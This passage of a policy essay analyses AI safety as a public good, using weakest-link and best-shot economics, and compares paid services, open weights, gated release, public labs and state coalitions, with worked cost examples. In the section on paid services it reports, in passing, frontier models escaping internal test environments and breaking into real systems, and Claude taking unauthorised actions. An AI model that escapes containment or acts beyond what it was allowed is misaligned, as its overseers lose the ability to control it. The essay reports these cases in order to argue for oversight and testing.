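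A government could still keep the mixture going by buying the older weights, but their price would rise. In the example with the doubled lead, the developer would want at least 750 million dollars a year, most of the cost of training a frontier model. A government that expects the supply of open models to shrink would do better to sign the contract early, while the developer still has little to lose by agreeing. The contract would fix a price and a publication date for each future model.

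## What each regime does to safety

When a government buys the weights of an older model and publishes them, it gives a cheap tool to its citizens and to anyone who wants to break into a hospital's records. The patients would be harmed even if they had never bought or used the model. A safeguard that prevents the break-in protects all the patients at once, whether or not they helped pay for it. Safety, meaning fewer accidents and less misuse for everyone, is therefore nonrival and nonexcludable. Some people who work on AI governance think safety is the public good that matters, whatever kind of good the model itself is.

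### Safety as the public good

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (March 2025), Blomquist, Siegel and 14 colleagues from institutions in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere argue that markets supply too little safety because a developer pays the whole cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit. They distinguish safety from the things that produce it, such as chips, specialists and published research.

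Blomquist and colleagues draw lessons from older problems. In climate policy, countries free ride on one another's efforts. In health, monitoring for disease in one country protects the others, because an outbreak can spread anywhere. Nuclear safety began with national rules, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to improvements in the United States before it influenced international standards. Aviation and food safety developed in much the same way. They conclude that AI safety could also start with national and regional rules and build up from there.

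The nuclear precedent applies well to accidents inside laboratories, since most frontier laboratories are in a few countries whose governments can inspect them. It applies less well to published weights, which, unlike a reactor, can be moved outside a regulator's jurisdiction.

The paper also questions its own framing. If safety is everyone's concern, the few companies and states that create most of the risk can shift responsibility to everyone else. But people can share a benefit without sharing the duty to provide it. Clean air benefits a whole city, yet the law still makes the power station responsible for cleaning up.

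A harder problem is that safety research and capabilities research overlap. A method for seeing inside a model helps people supervise it, but may also help them build a more powerful one. Companies can exploit this overlap by presenting ordinary progress as safety research. Blomquist and colleagues argue that some safety work can be cleanly separated from capabilities work, such as tools that detect harmful output, testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms. They accept that research on making models reliably do what people intend cannot. It therefore makes sense to publish all of the separable work, but not necessarily all safety research.

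### How separate efforts add up

Free riding hurts some kinds of protection more than others. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules. Protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts under *total effort*, on whoever does least under *weakest link*, and on whoever does most under *best shot*. The economist Scott Barrett gives an example of each in Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*. A stable climate takes total effort. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, and the last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. If health workers there had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, the disease would still be around. Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful mission, and a single country would gain enough to pay for it alone.

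The Berkeley economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the rules to computer security. His model is easy to follow with invented numbers. Suppose four AI developers could each cause the same kind of accident. A unit of safety effort costs 10 million dollars, and $x$ units bring the yearly chance of an accident down to $e^{-x}$. Each developer would lose 200 million dollars in an accident, so it adds effort until the next unit saves exactly what it costs:

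$$200\,e^{-x} = 10, \quad \text{so} \quad e^{-x} = 0.05.$$

Developers who decide separately stop at a 5 per cent chance. Under total effort that is too early, because one more unit protects all four, whose combined loss would be 800 million dollars. They would do best to continue until the chance is 10/800, or 1.25 per cent. Under the weakest link rule, one more unit of protection requires all four to spend 10 million dollars each, so as a group they would stop at 40/800, which is also 5 per cent. Separate decisions can therefore reach the best result for the group.

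Now suppose the accident would also cost people outside the four companies 7.2 billion dollars, which brings the total loss to 8 billion.

| Rule | Chance of an accident when developers decide separately | Best for the four developers | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 5% | 1.25% | 0.125% |
| Weakest link | 5% at best | 5% | 0.5% |
| Best shot | 5% | 1.25% | 0.125% |

Hirshleifer found that people supply far too little of a best-shot good and come closer to the right amount of a weakest-link good. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed this. But Hirshleifer's result is about a community whose members both supply the good and enjoy it. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, people supply too little of even a weakest-link good, and in the example the chance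 of an accident is ten times too high.

It can also go wrong among the developers. If one of the four would lose only 50 million dollars, it stops at a 20 per cent chance, and the other three gain nothing by doing more. If each expects the others to do nothing, none has a reason to start. Varian also shows that when costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people join it, much as an ability is more likely to get out when ten developers hold it than when one does.

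Different parts of AI safety follow different rules. Shared research is mostly best shot, since one team's method can serve every laboratory. But nobody knows in advance which team will succeed, so it makes sense to fund several. Finding and fixing flaws in widely used software is closer to total effort. Accident prevention is total effort when accidents are small and local, and weakest link when a single accident could harm people everywhere.

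Safeguards against misuse are weakest link, with a qualification. Somebody who wants help with an attack picks the least guarded model that is good enough. If model $i$ has ability $A_i$ and safeguards of strength $s_i$, the protection against an attack that needs ability $a$ is

$$S(a) = \min\{\, s_i : A_i \ge a \,\}.$$

A careless developer with a weak model does little damage, but one with a strong model undoes everyone else's safeguards for any task its own model can do. Good safeguards on a leading model still protect people until an unguarded model catches up.

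The rules also call for different remedies. A best-shot good needs money for a few good teams and a requirement to publish. A weakest-link good needs a minimum standard that binds everybody. Varian shows that in the weakest-link case a court should set a level of due care and charge only those who fall below it, because making whoever causes a failure pay for it isn't enough. Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours something similar. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect them from such claims.

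### Weights that anyone can study and alter

Open weights help most with the best-shot part of safety. A university with enough chips can study the model's internals, test it in ways its developer never considered and repeat other people's experiments. The best idea may come from someone the developer would never have hired. Publishing the weights also spreads power, because no company can later cut off a user it dislikes or a country in a dispute with the US government. It does so only partly, because a few firms still own most of the chips.

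The drawback of open weights is that the developer loses control of the model. If researchers find a dangerous flaw a month after release, the operator of a paid service can fix it for all users at once. A publisher of open weights can only offer a corrected version and hope that people install it, but those who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used software designed for testing defences, which directs AI agents to find and exploit weak points. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. The agency attributed the low cost of these attacks to the wide availability of the tools, "combined with cheap,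 capable open models or illegal API resellers".

That phrase covers both open weights and paid services, since resellers offer access to models otherwise available only through an account with the provider. The NCSC did not say how many attacks involved each, so readers cannot tell from its report how many would have happened without open models.

The attacks were unsophisticated and noisy enough to detect easily. They exploited old weaknesses such as forgotten keys, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Lowering the cost of attacks matters even if, as supporters of open weights can fairly say, the models taught attackers nothing new. Another part of Varian's paper helps to explain why.

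In that model, a defender and an attacker each decide how much effort to put in. The outcome depends on each side's cost of effort divided by what it has at stake. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up. Otherwise the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacker keeps trying. Suppose a clinic would lose 1 million dollars in a break-in, a thief would gain 100,000, and a day's work costs either of them 1,000. The ratios are 0.001 for the clinic and 0.01 for the thief, so the thief gives up. If AI cuts the cost of the thief's day to 50 dollars, the thief's ratio falls to 0.0005 and the thief keeps trying. If the clinic's cost also falls to 50 dollars, its ratio falls to 0.00005 and the thief gives up again.

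Cheap AI therefore does harm mainly when attackers benefit from the lower cost before defenders do. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC's David Chismon expects this in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Defenders have gained something, though. Martin reports that large software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update and that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in a month. When the article appeared on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, but three weeks later the NCSC was reporting one.

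The claim that open models add nothing new may not stay true either. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built, although AISI had planted no flaw in it. If open models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, people will be able to download a model with that ability by about mid-2027.

### Paid services and the reward for speed

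A provider that sells access to a model keeps controls it would lose by publishing the model, so Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 for every user at once. But a provider can monitor only its own models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a law firm's summary of Anthropic's findings, notes that capable attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. Anthropic's records therefore probably understate what the best attackers do. They also contain evidence that AI let unskilled attackers work at the level of much better ones, so monitoring did not keep all unskilled attackers out.

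Monitoring customers also doesn't help with accidents that happen before a model has customers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of internal test environments in the summer of 2026, and that some broke into real systems while pursuing a goal. Outsiders usually learn of such events only if the company tells them. Anthropic now has evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company with access much like an employee's. This narrows the gap between what the company knows and what outsiders know, although Anthropic chose whom to invite.

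Companies that sell AI services also gain from releasing models quickly. If OpenAI had spent another month testing GPT-5 for safety while its rivals carried on, it could have lost up to a third of the model's three-month lead and up to 500 million dollars in gross profit. If all the developers had waited a month, they would have kept their relative positions and each would have lost far less. Each company may therefore prefer that all of them delay but still refuse to delay alone.

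Anthropic weakened its promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds unless safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes one of the company's reasons, that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections.

Amodei's answer to the race, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company makes others copy its methods. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

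Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Anthropic's lead also makes its rivals race towards more powerful AI. Amodei admits this tension. He holds that a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' practices, but concedes that a company that is behind can also do so to some extent. The recruiting argument is plausible for practices that cost little to copy, such as publishing a risk report, but much less so for a delay that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

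Events in 2026 suggest that voluntary caution is inconsistent. In mid-August OpenAI adopted new safety practices after finding that its coming model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed its safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By 1 September Anthropic had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Both companies deserve credit for responding to warnings, but each decided for itself which warnings justified a delay.

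### Gatekeepers

Gated release, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, is meant to give defenders the saving in Varian's model before attackers get it. This head start helps only if defenders use it to fix weaknesses. The attacks that the NCSC reported in November relied on weaknesses that organisations had known about or could have found years earlier, and a private preview of a model won't help a company that doesn't install its updates. Gated release is better suited to flaws that nobody has yet discovered, which models like Mythos are unusually good at finding.

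Amodei's second essay describes three separate measures that press reports have partly conflated. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that spot dangerous requests, are good enough. It has limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tests the model and improves monitoring. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers can still use every model already on sale.

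The three measures address different risks. Holding back a release reduces misuse, but only until somebody else releases an equally able model with weaker safeguards. Limiting staff use reduces the risk of accidents like the one in the summer. Delaying training gives the company time to protect its weights from theft and to work on alignment (making a model behave as people intend) before it has a more powerful model. The pause costs Anthropic sales. Its shares still jumped on the news, according to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but one day's trading, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, is weak evidence of how long investors would tolerate a pause.

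Restricting access to advanced AI gives power to the gatekeeper, who decides which hospitals count as defenders, which banks wait and which rivals never get in. Blomquist and colleagues list human control over decisions among the things that could count as a global public good, because people can lose it whether or not they helped build AI. By that standard, restricting access can protect people from hackers but also make them less safe by giving the gatekeeper some of that control.

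In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why a company that is winning the race for customers should set the industry's pace. Amodei's proposals partly answer this question. He wants laws that require risk assessments, tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and evaluators inside every company (summarised by Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He would also let the government block the training or release of a model that reached a dangerous level of ability without matching safeguards. He prefers this to a cap on computing for research because it rewards companies for making their models safer. He rejects a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

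A law would let officials, rather than companies, decide who gets access, but the secret list of trusted partners in the United States shows that officials can also do this badly. Published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would limit the discretion of whoever decides. Security may justify keeping some test results secret, but it seems a poor reason to hide how to apply.

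### Governments as suppliers and inspectors

A public laboratory has no subscribers to lose, so it can delay a release by a month for safety tests. It can also publish its training data and methods for outsiders to inspect. If its model stays about a year behind the frontier, publishing the weights adds little to the risk of misuse, because attackers can already download something as good. If it caught up with the leaders, it would face the same decision about its weights as any company, but with less profit motive to withhold them.

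But governments race too. Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each state fears that its rivals will spend on weapons or economic advantage while it spends on safety. A national laboratory may also feel pressure to deliver something before an election.

A state that provides AI to its citizens gains a different kind of power from a company's. It could see what people ask, and it would both supply the service and judge its safety. The United States had the same conflict of roles with nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress split it up in 1974. A public AI service would need these roles separated from the start, with an inspector whose budget the service does not control. It would also need a law against using private conversations for other purposes.

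The case for public funding is strongest in safety research. No laboratory can charge its rivals for a published method, so each will spend too little on finding one. Governments can pay for that research whether companies, universities or the state build the models.

### States that share and states left out

A coalition of states can do the best-shot work well. Its members can pool money, run joint tests and share the results, and they lose nothing if a non-member copies a good method. On weakest-link problems, a coalition can fail because of the states it leaves out. Smallpox eradication depended on Somalia as much as on the rich countries. Strict coalition rules may even push developers to move somewhere laxer, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight".

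Developing countries also object that rich countries might use safety rules to keep them from catching up. They raised the same worry in the climate negotiations, which settled on "common but differentiated responsibilities". The formula for safeguards supports a similar division, with the heavy duties falling on the few states where leading developers work. A country where nobody trains or publishes a model near the frontier is not a weak link, so it needs no licensing system for frontier laboratories, though it does need help to protect its hospitals and power stations.

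Those states are also rivals. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip restrictions, and welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while it and its allies restricted computer sales there. Neither side wants accidents, so narrow agreements on them look more achievable than a common rule on open weights, which Chinese developers use to win customers.

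Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive findings through trusted intermediaries. They add that countries with advanced AI that are outside the rivalry could lead on safety, though the most capable states are now competing with each other.

### Chips for monitoring and research

Nearly all of this work uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. Suppose a filter reads every request and answer, using 5 per cent as much chip time as writing the answer. When the chips have spare capacity, the filter costs little more than electricity. When they are fully used, a rack that could have produced 400,000 tokens per second for customers produces about 19,000 fewer. The filter mostly protects other people, so the customers whose requests are delayed gain almost nothing from it.

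Hosts of open models have even less reason to pay for a safety filter, since they compete on price and a host that drops the filter can charge less than the others. A law requiring all hosts to use one would remove that incentive, but it would not apply to people who run the model on their own machines.

Safety research faces the same competition inside each company. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. When Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Safety research also competes for staff. Rojas reports that Anthropic's delay includes moving more than 100 technical staff from training and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

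Congestion tolls would make safety worse if nobody corrected for the public benefit of safety work. Suppose an outside evaluator needs 20,000 chip-hours to test a new model in a week when customers are paying 5 dollars an hour. The test would cost 100,000 dollars and prevent expected harm of 2 million dollars, or 20 cents for each of ten million people. The evaluator has only 60,000 dollars and the people the test would protect aren't bidding, so the chips go to the customers. A hospital's security team could lose out to a marketing firm in the same way during a wave of cyberattacks.

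The simplest correction is to give evaluators and defenders money to buy chip time at the market price. This ordinarily works, but public bodies set budgets once a year, and the price can jump in the week a developer launches a model, when evaluators need chip time most. Reserved capacity is better for those weeks. Weitzman's argument for quantity limits applies, because missing a pre-launch test does far more harm than running it a little inefficiently.

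The obvious objection to reserving chips for safety work is that some will sit idle. A developer with 100,000 chips that sets aside 5,000 for safety teams, evaluators and defenders gives up 131 million dollars a year, at 3 dollars per chip per hour. But if the reserve is busy only 40 per cent of the time, the developer can sell the remaining hours at half price to customers who agree that safety work may interrupt theirs. Those sales bring in 39 million dollars, which cuts the cost to about 92 million. Somebody outside the company should be able to check that the reserve exists, since the developer will be most tempted to use it for other work when chips are short.

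A longer pause also lets companies run the tests with fewer chips at once. Anthropic will try keeping each new frontier model out of its capabilities research for 14 days, while Amodei recommends that legislation require 60 days or more. If full testing of a model takes 2 million chip-hours, finishing in 14 days takes about 6,000 chips and finishing in 60 days takes about 1,400, so a short pause favours the companies with the most spare chips.

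### Regimes and risks

| Regime | Misuse | Accidents | Concentration of power | What outsiders can learn | Chips for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service | Provider can monitor and cut off users, but resellers get round it | Competition shortens testing; provider can withdraw a model | A few firms | What the firm discloses | Compete with sales |
| Gated release | Low until an equal model is public | Gate does nothing about accidents before release | Whoever picks the users | Little, except for chosen evaluators | Easier to spare, with few users |
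| Open weights, many hosts | Anyone can remove safeguards | Outsiders can find flaws; nobody can recall copies | Low for models, high for chips | Most, especially with open training data | Price competition squeezes them out |
| Public provision | Depends on whether the state publishes its weights | Less commercial pressure, some rivalry between states | The state, unless a separate body inspects it | A lot, if the law requires it | Governments can set them aside |
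| Coalition of states | Members can limit it; non-members may not | Common standards inside, none outside | The strongest member | Members share results | By quota |
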